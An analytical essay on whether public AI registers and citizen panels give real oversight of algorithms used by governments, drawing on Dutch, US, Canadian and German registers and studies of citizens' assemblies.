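# Do public registers and citizen panels give real oversight of deployed AI?

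## What counts as oversight of a deployed AI system

Public authorities use algorithms to help decide how to treat individual people, and many have looked for ways to give the public some control over these systems. One way is the AI register, a public list in which an authority describes the algorithms or AI systems it uses. Another is the citizen panel, a group of ordinary people whom an authority, or sometimes a company, asks how AI should be used. Registers produce written descriptions and panels produce written advice, which may or may not change what an AI system does.

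Suppose a city uses an algorithm, like the one Amsterdam built and piloted, to decide whose welfare application its staff investigate. An applicant with a high score waits longer, hands over more paperwork and may lose the benefit. For residents to have a say over the algorithm, they would first have to know about it, and a letter announcing a routine check need not mention any software. Somebody would then have to work out whether the scores are fair, raise the question with the city, and get a reply that could lead to changes.

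### Four conditions

Writers on algorithms often start from an account of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wrote with the European Union in mind. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the welfare case, the actor is the city, which is the operator, the body that runs a system and is answerable for its use. The forum could be the city council, a court, an ombudsman or a newspaper.

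Being held to account differs from volunteering information because consequences could follow, even if they never do. Bovens counts even fairly mild consequences, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, as well as a veto with which the forum blocks or amends a decision. The forum does not need the power to impose consequences itself. An audit office usually cannot enforce its findings, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency.

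Applied to an AI system in use, this gives four conditions for oversight:

1. People outside the operator can learn that the system exists and what it does.
2. Someone who is able to judge the system looks at it.
3. The operator has to answer that person's or body's questions.
4. The answer can lead to a change in the system, or to its end.

The same four conditions apply to every instrument in the sections that follow.

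The last condition is stricter than anything in Bovens, who counts a fine or a ruined career as a consequence even if the algorithm keeps scoring applicants as before. The test is looser in another respect, because Bovens treats accountability as happening after the fact. He classes consultation and participation separately because they lack justification, judgement and consequences. That would exclude most citizen panels by definition, which seems too hasty. A board that can refuse a welfare algorithm before launch has more control over it than an auditor who reports three years later. Bovens concedes that the distinction is thin in practice.

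The people with the most at stake can rarely judge a statistical model themselves. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) addresses this by adding the public as a third party, beside the developer or operator and the regulator, who acts as the forum. Courts often settle disputes over harm. Oversight then depends largely on transparency intermediaries, the journalists, auditors, regulators, researchers and campaign groups that read disclosures on the public's behalf.

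### Why disclosure meets only one condition

If the city published everything it has on the welfare algorithm, including the source code, residents could learn that the algorithm exists. But Kemper and Kolkman (2019) point out in *Transparent to whom?* that an organisation can share all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the relevant audience cannot understand them. They conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Reading the code may also fail to reveal discrimination, because programmers seldom write it in as an explicit rule. It can emerge when a model learns from past data, and then a reviewer will not find it in the program text. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford identify the underlying mistake as equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

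Oversight also depends on what the city publishes. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records about a system, such as risk assessments and model specifications, from records the system produces as it runs. Broadly, the first kind describes what should happen and the second describes what did happen. A public description of the welfare algorithm is of the first kind, so an applicant who suspects that the algorithm flags one neighbourhood more than others would need the logs, or help from someone with access to them.

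Oversight also depends on who answers for the system's results. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes a public-sector personnel officer who relies on software she does not understand well enough to justify its results. If the public can demand an explanation from the administration but not from the company that designed the software, answerability exists in form only. Bovens calls the general version the problem of many hands, in which so many people have contributed to a decision that an outsider cannot tell whom to ask. For a welfare algorithm, they might include a caseworker, a data team, a supplier and an elected politician, each of whom can truthfully point to another's part in the decision.

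Disclosure still has value. Bovens treats open government as a prerequisite of accountability, since a forum needs information to judge officials. He also observes that officials who expect a bad verdict change their behavior in advance. A city might drop a doubtful variable from its model because it has to describe the model in public, even if nobody reads the description. This effect is plausible but very hard to observe, and it requires an operator who believes that somebody might look.

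### Informing, consulting and sharing power

Panels tend to have a different weakness. Participants do examine the system, and officials often reply, but the officials keep the decision. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes to rank eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result. She did not count the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. Above them are informing, where information flows one way, and consultation, where citizens give opinions with no assurance that anyone will act on them. The next rung is placation, where citizens sit on committees and advise, but the authorities keep the right to judge the advice. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, transfer power to citizens.

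"A Ladder of Citizen Participation" gives Philadelphia as one example of partnership. Residents rejected a weak advisory role in the city's plan for a federal grant and wrote a stronger one, which the city adopted word for word. They got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and technicians. The city's planning agency could not send a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The council kept the final veto, so even this fairly strong arrangement fell short of control. It worked partly because the residents could pay for expertise, which the ladder does not measure. Without such expertise, a group with a great deal of formal power over an algorithm may still be unable to judge it.

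### The instruments

An AI register, also called an algorithm register or AI inventory, has an entry for each system, with fields such as purpose, data, legal basis and human review. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first registers in 2020. On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, a register counts as "informing" unless it comes with a way for people to respond.

A standing board is a permanent committee of residents or appointed members that reviews systems one by one. It can ask questions about each one, sometimes before the authority has bought it. The rules that set up the board determine whether the operator has to follow the board's view.

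Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery (sortition), usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. Pfeffer and Newig's *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions* puts the usual size at roughly 80 to 160 people, who hear evidence and deliberate over several sessions before making recommendations. Smaller versions are called citizens' juries or panels.

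Participatory technology assessment is organised deliberation by lay people, meant to inform decisions about a technology while it is still being developed. The practice is decades older than the current interest in AI. It gives participants a chance to influence the technology that reviewers of a finished product lack, but there may be no particular system to examine yet.

An alignment target is the behaviour or values that a developer trains an AI model to follow. Some developers write theirs down, as Anthropic does in what it calls a constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Both have experimented with asking members of the public what such documents should contain. Here the operator is a company, which is not accountable to voters.

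### Influence on policy and influence on a system

A panel can affect AI policy or the behavior of a single system, and it often does one without the other. An assembly might persuade a parliament to require human review of automated welfare decisions. This policy could cover hundreds of systems, but applicants will not notice a change until someone writes the rule into procurement contracts and working routines. A standing board that gets a city to remove one variable from its welfare model changes that system but not the wider policy.

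Research on panels mostly measures their influence on authorities' decisions. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed how scholars have understood the consequences of such forums and found three approaches, all concerned with how authorities make decisions: a match between recommendations and decisions, consideration in the policy process, and structural change. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, a dissertation on climate assemblies, explicitly counts a recommendation that produced a law as having had impact, even if nobody implements the law properly. That is reasonable for a study of policy. But oversight of a deployed AI system has to affect the system itself, so a favourable resolution or a rewritten strategy is at most a step towards that. Similarly, AI developers can revise a published document without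 changing the model's behaviour.

### Showing that a panel was the cause

A system that changes after a panel makes recommendations may not have changed because of them. The operator may have already planned the change, or a supplier may have released a new version that month. Researchers commonly compare the text of the recommendations with the text of later policy and count the matches, but this method can't show whether the panel caused the change. Pfeffer cites a review in which 105 of 131 studies used it.

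*Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) shows that counting how many of a panel's ideas match later policy can overstate the panel's influence. In 2017 the Brussels regional parliament convened 40 residents, chosen by lot, who produced 74 ideas about transport. About three quarters of these matched something in the final mobility plan, which the government adopted in 2020. Vrydagh then compared the ideas with documents in which the governing coalition and the transport minister's party had set out what they wanted before the panel met. The first version of the plan adopted 32 ideas in full, but only seven of those were absent from the earlier documents. Policymakers he interviewed could not remember learning anything new from the residents.

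The text comparison overstated what the panel contributed to the plan's content, but it also missed the panel's political use entirely. Transport was a bitter subject in Brussels at the time, and policymakers said in the same interviews that the panel had given them the confidence to stand by a plan that took a clear position against cars, and evidence that ordinary people supported it.

A better test asks what would have happened without the panel. Pfeffer and colleagues did this for Berlin's climate assembly of 2022, whose 100 members made 47 proposals. For each one they checked whether it was new, whether policy then moved towards it, and whether the move would have come anyway, using official documents and the testimony of people close to the decisions. The value of any piece of evidence depends on a ratio:

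P(E | H, I) / P(E | not-H, I)

Here H is the hypothesis that the proposal caused the decision, E is the evidence, and I is what the researcher already knows. The ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the proposal caused the decision with how likely it would be otherwise. A minister's praise is about as likely either way, so the ratio is close to one and the praise is almost no evidence of influence. A novel proposal followed by change is expected if the panel was the cause, but it is also common when the panel was not. Consistent confirmation from several credible insiders is stronger evidence, because it would be very surprising if the panel had made no difference.

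Berlin's government said it had taken up 43 of the 47 proposals in whole or in part. Pfeffer found that four had a causal effect, two of them only in combination with other pressures. Another 39 had no effect, and 25 of those asked for things Berlin was already doing or would have done anyway. The remaining four were too uncertain to classify. Only nine of the 44 experts the team approached responded, and the analysis ends with the election of February 2023. It could also miss cases where a panel saved an existing plan from being dropped, since nothing new would appear on paper, so the interviewers began by asking whether any proposal had made a difference. Even with a generous allowance for error, far fewer proposals had an effect than the government said it had taken up.

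Pfeffer examined 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies and found substantial impact only in France, where about a third of the recommendations affected a decision, often in weakened form. Of the other five assemblies, two had very little impact and three had none. The French president had promised to pass the proposals to parliament or a referendum "without filter", and Pfeffer attributes the difference mainly to that delegation of power and to political leadership. This explanation is hard to test with one success among six cases, but it fits the fourth condition because the French assembly had a route from advice to decision before it met.

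For the welfare algorithm, proof would start with the city's plans from before the panel met, because they show what the city already intended. Dated versions of the model would also help, because researchers could run the old and new versions on the same applications to see whether different people now face investigation. Policy researchers can seldom check this so directly. The comparison would not show why the city made the change. That would require the reasons officials recorded when they decided, accounts from staff who were present, and a careful examination of other possible causes, such as a lawsuit, a budget cut or a local news story.

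## What a register entry says and leaves out

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched their registers together in September 2020, using software from the Finnish company Saidot. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) described the first entries. Helsinki's included chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking, and a system for managing the city library's materials. Amsterdam's included software for monitoring parking and sorting residents' reports of problems, and an algorithm that ranked reports of illegal holiday lets for investigation.

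Amsterdam and Helsinki promised that each system's entry would give an overview, the datasets, how the software processes them, how the city ensures inclusion, the risks, and whether a human oversees the tool. Residents could send feedback and take part in research meant to influence later systems. Entries also gave the name, department and contact details of the person responsible, according to VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency to public deployments*. Amsterdam wrote that all residents should have "understandable and current information" about how algorithms affect their lives, as quoted in Eurocities' *How does your city use and manage your digital data*. The registers were still in beta, and Saidot's chief executive told The Batch, for *Transparency for Smart Cities*, that agencies took part voluntarily.

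### How officials make an entry

The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022, and Amsterdam publishes entries there. An authority has to find its systems before it can describe them, which can be difficult. The Dutch consumer and competition regulator, the ACM, had 15 algorithms in the register by February 2026. Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at the ACM, explains in Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026) that the regulator had to decide what it counts as an algorithm before it could register any. The ACM has many directorates, each with its own way of working, and registration led it to update and expand its internal list.

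Officials then classify the system and fill in a form, following the Dutch interior ministry's publication standard, the *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2024). The standard has three categories: high-risk AI systems as defined in the EU's AI Act, "impactful algorithms", and everything else. The form allows 350 characters for the summary, 2,500 for most explanations and 5,000 for the technical description. The ministry asks for plain language in fields meant for the general public and allows harder language where the likely readers are regulators, journalists or experts.

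As of that version, no law obliged an authority to fill in any of the fields. Officials cannot publish an entry on the website without a name, a summary, an organisation, a status, contact details and a category. If they leave certain other fields empty, such as data, risk management or human intervention, visitors see the words "Field not filled in". The remaining fields are hidden when empty, including the written explanation of the legal basis, the link to the source code, and the link to any impact assessment, in which the operator sets out a system's risks to people and the measures taken against them. The field for explaining why officials skipped an assessment is also hidden when empty, so visitors may not know it exists.

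Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that the body registering a system is typically also the one using it, and that registers require no independent verification. The operator can therefore publish its own account of the system without an outside check.

### Reading one entry: Amsterdam's address checks

Amsterdam takes part in a national programme, known by its Dutch initials LAA, to find people registered at the wrong address. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *National Approach to Address Quality (LAA)*, is fairly full by the register's standards. The details below come from the version of 3 June 2025, which the city edited again that September.

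A resident can learn under "goal and impact" that the interior ministry uses risk profiles to analyse personal data and passes suspect addresses to the city. An official may decide to investigate, which may include a home visit. If the city concludes the registration is wrong, it writes to the resident and opens a formal procedure. Someone the city cannot trace loses their registration, and officials record their address as unknown. This can affect the public services they use.

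The data field lists the number of people registered at an address, the living area, and the function and status of the building. The city adds that it does not select on nationality, place of birth or anything derived from them. It explains under "human intervention" that a trained employee assesses every signal by hand. The risk section gives retention periods of six months for signals and ten years for the files of formal investigations. The entry links to the legal basis and a data protection assessment. In the technical description, the city openly describes the method, which consists of simple decision trees with a few selection factors and thresholds. The factors correlate with wrong registrations without necessarily causing them.

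A resident would have too little information to judge the system. The city gives no thresholds and does not explain which combinations of factors count. It claims that the algorithm can prioritise addresses with a more than 50 per cent chance of a wrong registration, but offers no results to support this. Even if the claim is true, nearly half of the selected households could be correctly registered. The city also does not report how many Amsterdam addresses the ministry flagged, how many visits followed, how often staff dismissed a signal, or whether some neighbourhoods got more visits than others.

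Some of the gaps look like carelessness. The theme and start date are blank. The source code link leads to a data protection assessment from 2018, although the ministry asks for that field to be left empty if no code is public. In the section on considerations, residents can read that they may object to a change in their registration, but not how or by when. The contact is a general mailbox for algorithms, but the 2020 register was supposed to list a responsible person.

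Much of the text isn't specific to Amsterdam either. The small municipality of Asten describes the programme's purpose in almost identical words in its Algorithm Register entry. Similar wording makes sense because both municipalities use the same system, but their residents learn how the programme works in general and little about how their own municipality uses it.

The ministry has its own entry for one of the risk profiles, the Algorithm Register's *Profile Occupancy rate National Approach to Address Quality (LAA)*, which is much more informative about the method:

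1. The software removes prison cells and divides the living area of each remaining address by the number of people registered there.
2. It selects addresses where the area per person is below a set limit.
3. It drops several groups, including addresses with too few residents and addresses where everyone registered is a first-degree relative.
4. It removes addresses that municipalities received in the previous 365 days, checks the rest against current data, and applies further rules based on past results.
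5. Municipalities receive the addresses that remain, decide whether to investigate, and report what they found.

A reader can work out from this that six unrelated adults in a small flat may get a visit when a couple with four children in the same flat would not. A city council could reasonably ask whether that is fair to students or migrant workers, but nobody could raise that question from Amsterdam's entry alone. The ministry still withholds the limits and leaves its impact assessment field blank, although Amsterdam links to an assessment for the programme.

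The ministry's state secretary had already made detailed information about the profiles public in August 2022 in response to a freedom-of-information request, according to the secretary's letter to parliament, *Modernisering Gemeentelijke Basisadministratie persoonsgegevens (GBA)* (2022).

### Two standards and the questions they ask

Amsterdam's and Helsinki's registers were also the basis for a second standard, which the city network Eurocities developed with nine cities and presented in its *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023). The two standards differ most on the issues a critic of an algorithm would want to raise.

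| Subject | Dutch standard (v1.0.10) | Eurocities standard (v0.3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One data field for what the system uses now, what its makers used to build it, or both | A required field, separate from the data the system uses in operation |
| Bias | No field; the instructions mention discrimination as an example of a risk | An optional field on biases in the data and how the city compensates for them |
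| Human review | Free text on how people use, check and correct the output | Free text on human intervention, plus performance monitoring |
| Objection | No field | A field for the objection procedure |

The difference matters most for systems that learn from past cases. If a model learned from ten years of fraud investigations, whom staff chose to investigate in those years affects its scores today. An official filling in the Dutch form could list the applicant's age and income as data without mentioning the old investigations. Omitting them would leave a required field empty on the Eurocities form. The difference matters less for the address checks, because people wrote those rules.

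It is harder to understand why the Dutch standard gives officials no dedicated place to explain how citizens can object. Its example for the considerations field, a car that scans parked vehicles, justifies a higher risk of wrongful fines partly on the ground that citizens can always object.

The Eurocities standard is better as written, but Peljto and colleagues note that "required" is not binding because cities take part voluntarily. All its fields are free text, so a city could answer the question about bias with one reassuring sentence. Neither standard has a field for attaching a model card or a datasheet, the structured documents in which developers describe a model's performance and the origin of its data.

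### Questions never asked and answers never given

A fact can be missing from an entry because the form has no field for it, or because officials left the field empty. Das and Guha (2026) call the first a structural omission and the second a reporting omission in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. The body that designs the register has to correct a structural omission by changing the form, while the agency that runs the system has to correct a reporting omission by filling in the field.

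Das and Guha searched for national and international registers in June and July 2026 and assembled 8,368 records covering 72 countries. One system can appear in several sources, so the number of records is not the number of systems. Because the wording of questions differs between registers, they mapped the questions onto 23 common fields, treating "human review required" and "human intervention" as the same field. They report 17 registers and similar instruments, but their statistics compare 120 pairs, which is the number 16 instruments would produce.

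The registers agree on the basics. Every one had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, 15 identified the type of technology, and 14 had a description and the stage of development or use. Few asked about the things an outsider needs in order to challenge a system:

- One, the US inventory, asked about appeals.
- Two, the Dutch and US ones, asked about risks.
- Two, the French and Dutch ones, asked about the legal basis.
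- Two, the French and US ones, asked about external evaluation.

These counts depend on how the researchers mapped the fields. For example, the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard* has an item on appeals among its oversight fields, but Das and Guha count only the United States as having one. Reclassifying a few fields would not change the overall pattern.

The forms are not becoming more alike either. Das and Guha measured the similarity of each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields they share by the total number of different fields across both. The average was 0.53. Pairs that governments introduced within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and pairs further apart averaged 0.504, a difference small enough to be chance.

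The US inventory has the broadest form, with 21 of the 23 fields, and the lowest completion rate. On average, only 54.9 per cent of its records have an answer in a given field. Argentina's five fields and Singapore's eight are all complete. The average US record still contains between 11 and 12 answers, more than twice as many as Argentina's. But agencies often leave some fields empty, including the one on appeals, so readers looking for that information often won't find it.

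Das and Guha do not establish why the American records are so incomplete. One possible reason is that 44.6 per cent describe systems in development, for which an agency may have no evaluation or appeal process to report yet. A long form also gives agencies more chances to skip something. Across all the registers, the blanks are concentrated in certain fields of certain registers. Of the 187 combinations of register and field, 115 were complete for every record and 24 were less than half complete.

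Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms against a checklist derived from Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, or MaKI, covers AI in public administration and had 115 active systems in May 2026. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were blank for every system the auditors analysed, with no explanation. The Plattform Lernende Systeme, which presents more than 1,300 AI projects, has no such fields. Neither platform lets the public attach feedback to individual entries.

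The audit is somewhat harsh on the second platform, which is meant to promote research and innovation, not to account for government decisions. The auditors also acknowledge that their checklist gives a missing institutional logo the same weight as missing results from a fundamental rights assessment. MaKI's shortcomings are harder to excuse, because its stated role is to be the central transparency register for the federal administration.

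Amsterdam's entries have similar blanks. The Algorithm Register's list for the *Municipality of Amsterdam* includes software that compares faces to catch people registering with someone else's document. The city classes it as impactful and in use, but the impact assessment field is not filled in. A resident has no way of telling whether the city did no assessment or did one and failed to record it.

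### When two sources describe the same country

Das and Guha also checked whether national registers and international collections describe the same systems. They compared names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions for seven countries and found 490 possible matches, of which they confirmed 81 after reading through them.

Norway had the largest overlap between its own register and Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection covering Europe. Of the 65 Norwegian records in the collection, 48 also appeared among the 179 in Norway's register. For France, the researchers confirmed 17 matches between lists of 120 and 80. The Dutch register had 1,507 records and the European collection had 168 for the Netherlands, but only nine matched. For the UK, six records matched between two lists of more than 130 each.

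They caution that these are only the verified matches, not all that exist. Two officials may describe the same system under different names, in different languages or at different times, and one list may combine what another splits into several records. An unmatched record therefore doesn't prove that the system is missing from the other list, but it does suggest that a journalist who finds an algorithm in one list may have trouble looking it up in the other.

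The sources also differ in the kind of system they describe. In the Dutch register, 91 per cent of records concerned systems in operation, whereas 65.5 per cent of Colombia's concerned systems in development. Five organisations accounted for 58.2 per cent of the US records. Comparing the lengths of two governments' registers would give a badly misleading picture of how much AI each uses.

### Describing the tool but not the people who use it

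Even a fully completed register entry can leave out much of what matters. In November 2025 Canada published its first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems from 42 organisations. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry, treating a public-sector algorithm as a combination of software, office procedure and staff judgement. They coded what each entry mentioned under these headings and noted what was absent.

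The entries described software and its benefits well, citing faster work, smaller backlogs and better accuracy. Departments rarely explained how they train staff to interpret the output, what officers may do when they disagree with it, or how often it is wrong. Some called a system a pilot or an experiment, but many described tasks where errors are inevitable, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning errors. About a quarter of the entries (24.4 per cent) did not specify data practices.

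Government employees were the intended users of 86.3 per cent of the systems. Many of these, such as drafting tools and internal chatbots, probably have no bearing on the public, but a tool used only by staff can still affect people outside government. Staff at the Canada Border Services Agency, for example, use a name-matching system that helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether a match is a hint to the officer or triggers a compulsory check.

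The researchers' evidence is limited to descriptions, so they can show that an entry doesn't mention training but not that staff went untrained. It is also limited to a first draft of the register. Scassa explains in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the government called this draft a minimum viable product and consulted on its design until the end of March 2026. A later version could add the missing fields, but departments would then have to fill them in, as the American inventory shows.

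### The case for thin entries

Some of officials' reasons for keeping entries short are good. Martijn Ridderbos, a board member of the Dutch regulator ACM, told Digital Government that fully disclosing certain algorithms could undermine its supervision of companies. ACM staff therefore describe how such an algorithm works technically but leave out sources and specific methods. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets them withhold information on similar grounds, including health and safety, law enforcement, commercial interests and the risk that people will "game" a process. Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) adds state secrets and privacy.

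The risk of gaming is a fair reason to withhold the thresholds used in the address checks. If the ministry published the minimum number of residents and the limit on living area, a landlord who crowds tenants into a flat could register just few enough of them to escape selection. But that risk doesn't justify withholding the share of home visits that found a wrong registration, or instructions for objecting, because these would give the landlord very little help. They are also the facts that a resident or a councillor could use most easily.

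Administrative burden is a more ordinary concern. The Dutch standard requires every organisation that uses an algorithm to register it separately, so hundreds of municipalities could each have to describe the same national system. The obvious solution is to copy a shared text. It might be better for the ministry to write one full description and for each municipality to add only its own numbers, procedures and contact person. Spijker advises other authorities to start sharing and avoid getting stuck on definitions. That will probably put more systems on the register but make each entry somewhat worse.

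Longer entries are also harder to read. The Amsterdam text on address checks is already long, and few residents would want to read another page on error rates. Peljto and colleagues suggest linking to technical documents, so that most people can read a short entry while specialists consult the rest. Das and Guha propose a small common core with additional modules on subjects such as risk, evaluation and appeals. They also want registers to show whether a field is missing from the form or was left unanswered.

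None of these arguments justifies leaving a field blank without explanation. An authority that withholds a threshold to prevent evasion can say so there in one sentence, giving a reason that a journalist or an ombudsman can test. "Field not filled in" could equally mean that the information is secret, the assessment is unfinished or the official ran out of time.

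## Which systems get listed, and what happens to entries over time

Readers can learn that a system exists even from an entry with blank fields, but if there is no entry, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. Whether a system is listed depends first on whether a law or government policy requires it. These requirements often cover only risky systems, and the operator usually decides which ones are risky. Governments also exempt some uses from publication, mostly in policing and fraud control.

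A city that didn't want to disclose its welfare algorithm could class it as a minor aid to staff, or argue that publication would help fraudsters. In the Netherlands, the city could also choose not to register it.

### The Dutch dispute over compulsory listing

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 675 entries on 1 January 2025 to about 1,000 that September, the interior ministry told parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). By April 2026, more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300 entries, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). By that summer the register held 1,507 records, by Das and Guha's count. The ministry wants 1,600 by the end of the year.

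The register has more than doubled in about eighteen months, but nobody has a reliable count of the algorithms that ought to be in it. In July 2023 the government promised that the register would be up to date in 2025. According to a letter from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), this meant that authorities would list at least their high-risk algorithms, which is much less than listing all of them. Campaigners had hoped for more. In December 2024 Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) called a complete register in 2025 unattainable and criticised agencies for looking to each other for leadership and treating transparency as a risk.

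Members of parliament asked in January 2025 whether the law should require registration. In September, the state secretary replied that the time was not right for a legal duty. Government departments had already promised to list their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year, and the ministry was turning its guidance on responsible use, the Algorithm Framework, into norms that IT auditors could check. Each authority's leaders would then answer to their own elected council for the auditor's verdict, and regulators would provide a further check.

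This argument has some merit, because a legal duty to list systems would produce more entries without making them accurate, and an auditor might catch errors that readers of the register could not. But auditors check an organisation against a standard, and as long as listing is voluntary, an authority breaks no rule by listing nothing.

The state secretary also asked the central government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, to examine the quality and completeness of the registrations. "Completeness" could mean that every field has an answer or that every system has an entry. By April 2026, Digital Government described the assignment as a study of how organisations experience the publication process and how consistently they fill in entries. Such a study would probably not identify systems missing from the register. The government's long letter to parliament of 10 July 2026 contains no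 results from the audit (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering*, 2026).

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which coordinates the supervision of algorithms, disagrees with the government about waiting to make registration compulsory. In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), it rated progress on registration as insufficient, as it had six months earlier. It wrote that public bodies have listed only some of their algorithms because registration is compulsory almost nowhere, and it called for them to be required to register soon.

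Ministries' main practical objection is that they lack staff. The housing minister, Keijzer, planned to have all impactful algorithms in the register by the end of 2026 but warned that many agencies are short of IT specialists, who are also needed to replace old systems. The shortage is real, but an agency without the staff to describe an algorithm in a few thousand characters may also lack the staff to check it, which weakens the case for leaving its systems unlisted.

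### What the ten largest municipalities listed

The best evidence on what a voluntary register misses comes from a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, compared the municipalities' register entries with news reports, audits and the municipalities' own statements. She also used the Dutch freedom-of-information law to request every impact assessment and bias analysis for algorithms in use since January 2022 that fell within the request's scope. It covered risk profiling and fraud detection in social services and enforcement, where a mistake does people the most harm.

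| Municipality | In use | Retired | In development | Total entries | Response to the records request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 46 | 9 | 11 | 66 | Released documents, 3 to 4 months late |
| Utrecht | 34 | 7 | 0 | 41 | Released documents, 3 to 4 months late |
| The Hague | 26 | 8 | 3 | 37 | No documents after more than 6 months |
| Rotterdam | 17 | 1 | 0 | 18 | No reply; published some documents after 7 months |
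| Groningen | 14 | 0 | 1 | 15 | Released documents within weeks |
| Tilburg | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No documents after more than 6 months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Released documents on time |

The differences are far too large to reflect how much each city uses algorithms. Rotterdam had 18 entries, but its audit office had identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms. Bagchi writes that nearly all municipalities use software to check parked cars and to compare faces at the passport desk, but only some register it.

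Breda is the most worrying case. The investigative outlet Follow the Money reported in 2024 that the city had combined data on residents of deprived neighbourhoods to look for fraud and organised crime, and had made intrusive home visits based on the results. The city ignored the advice of its own data protection officer and told the journalists that it had carried on despite knowing it had no legal basis. Breda had no entries in the register, and residents learned what the city had done from reporters.

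An empty list does not always mean secrecy. Nijmegen had no entries either, but it was the only municipality to release its documents within the legal time limit. It had told its council in May 2024 that it would join the register but had apparently not got round to it.

Bagchi's requests also show how much work an outsider has to do when a register is incomplete. The law gives an authority four weeks to decide on a request, which it can extend by two weeks. The law covers only documents that already exist, so she could not ask a city for a list of its algorithms unless the city had made one. Eindhoven first wanted to suspend her request, saying it was too extensive and that only one employee knew about the algorithms in question. A month later it reported that it had no algorithms of that kind, which seems inconsistent with its first reply.

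Tilburg used algorithms of the kind Bagchi had asked about but had no impact assessments for them. None of the 13 entries in its register described profiling or fraud detection, so the register probably omitted the systems that most needed an entry.

Bagchi could analyse documents on eleven algorithms from four municipalities. Seven were meant to find people who break rules, and four to help people, for instance by spotting debts early. Several of the tools were data analysis without much of an algorithm. Her sample is small and over-represents cities with orderly files. The entry counts are also a rough measure, since cities may split one system into several entries or combine several systems into one.

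Bits of Freedom wants the law to require register entries for impactful algorithms, and wants municipalities to publish their impact assessments without waiting for a request. Officials would then redact sensitive passages when they finish an assessment, instead of having to find everyone responsible months later. Publishing the assessments seems the more useful proposal, because they contain the legal reasoning and expected risks that short register entries tend to leave out.

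### Countries where listing is compulsory

In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to use its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which had been voluntary. The requirement is government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress in its report on the government's use of AI that March. Das and Guha found more than 130 in the summer of 2026, roughly four times as many, which suggests that the requirement, the criticism or both had some effect. But the count doesn't include tools that departments have left out, so we can't tell from it how many are missing.

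An executive order and a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, require US federal agencies to list their AI uses. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tracked three annual releases of these lists. The number of entries grew from 710 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, far more than any voluntary register has collected. News outlets reported that federal uses of AI more than doubled in 2025, but the files the researchers used grew by about 69 per cent.

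The inventory remained incomplete despite the legal duty. Das and colleagues cite an earlier study in which roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published their required inventories. They also cite the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. Even so, American researchers can name the agencies that broke the rule, which Bagchi could not do with Breda.

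### Who decides that a system is risky

Each Dutch authority decides whether a system belongs in category A (high-risk AI), B (impactful algorithms) or C (everything else). The Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, the prime minister's department, reviewed its algorithms in 2024, concluded that one was impactful and published it. It told parliament it therefore needed no further plan. The department may well be right, since it deals with few members of the public, but outsiders can see only the algorithm it chose to list.

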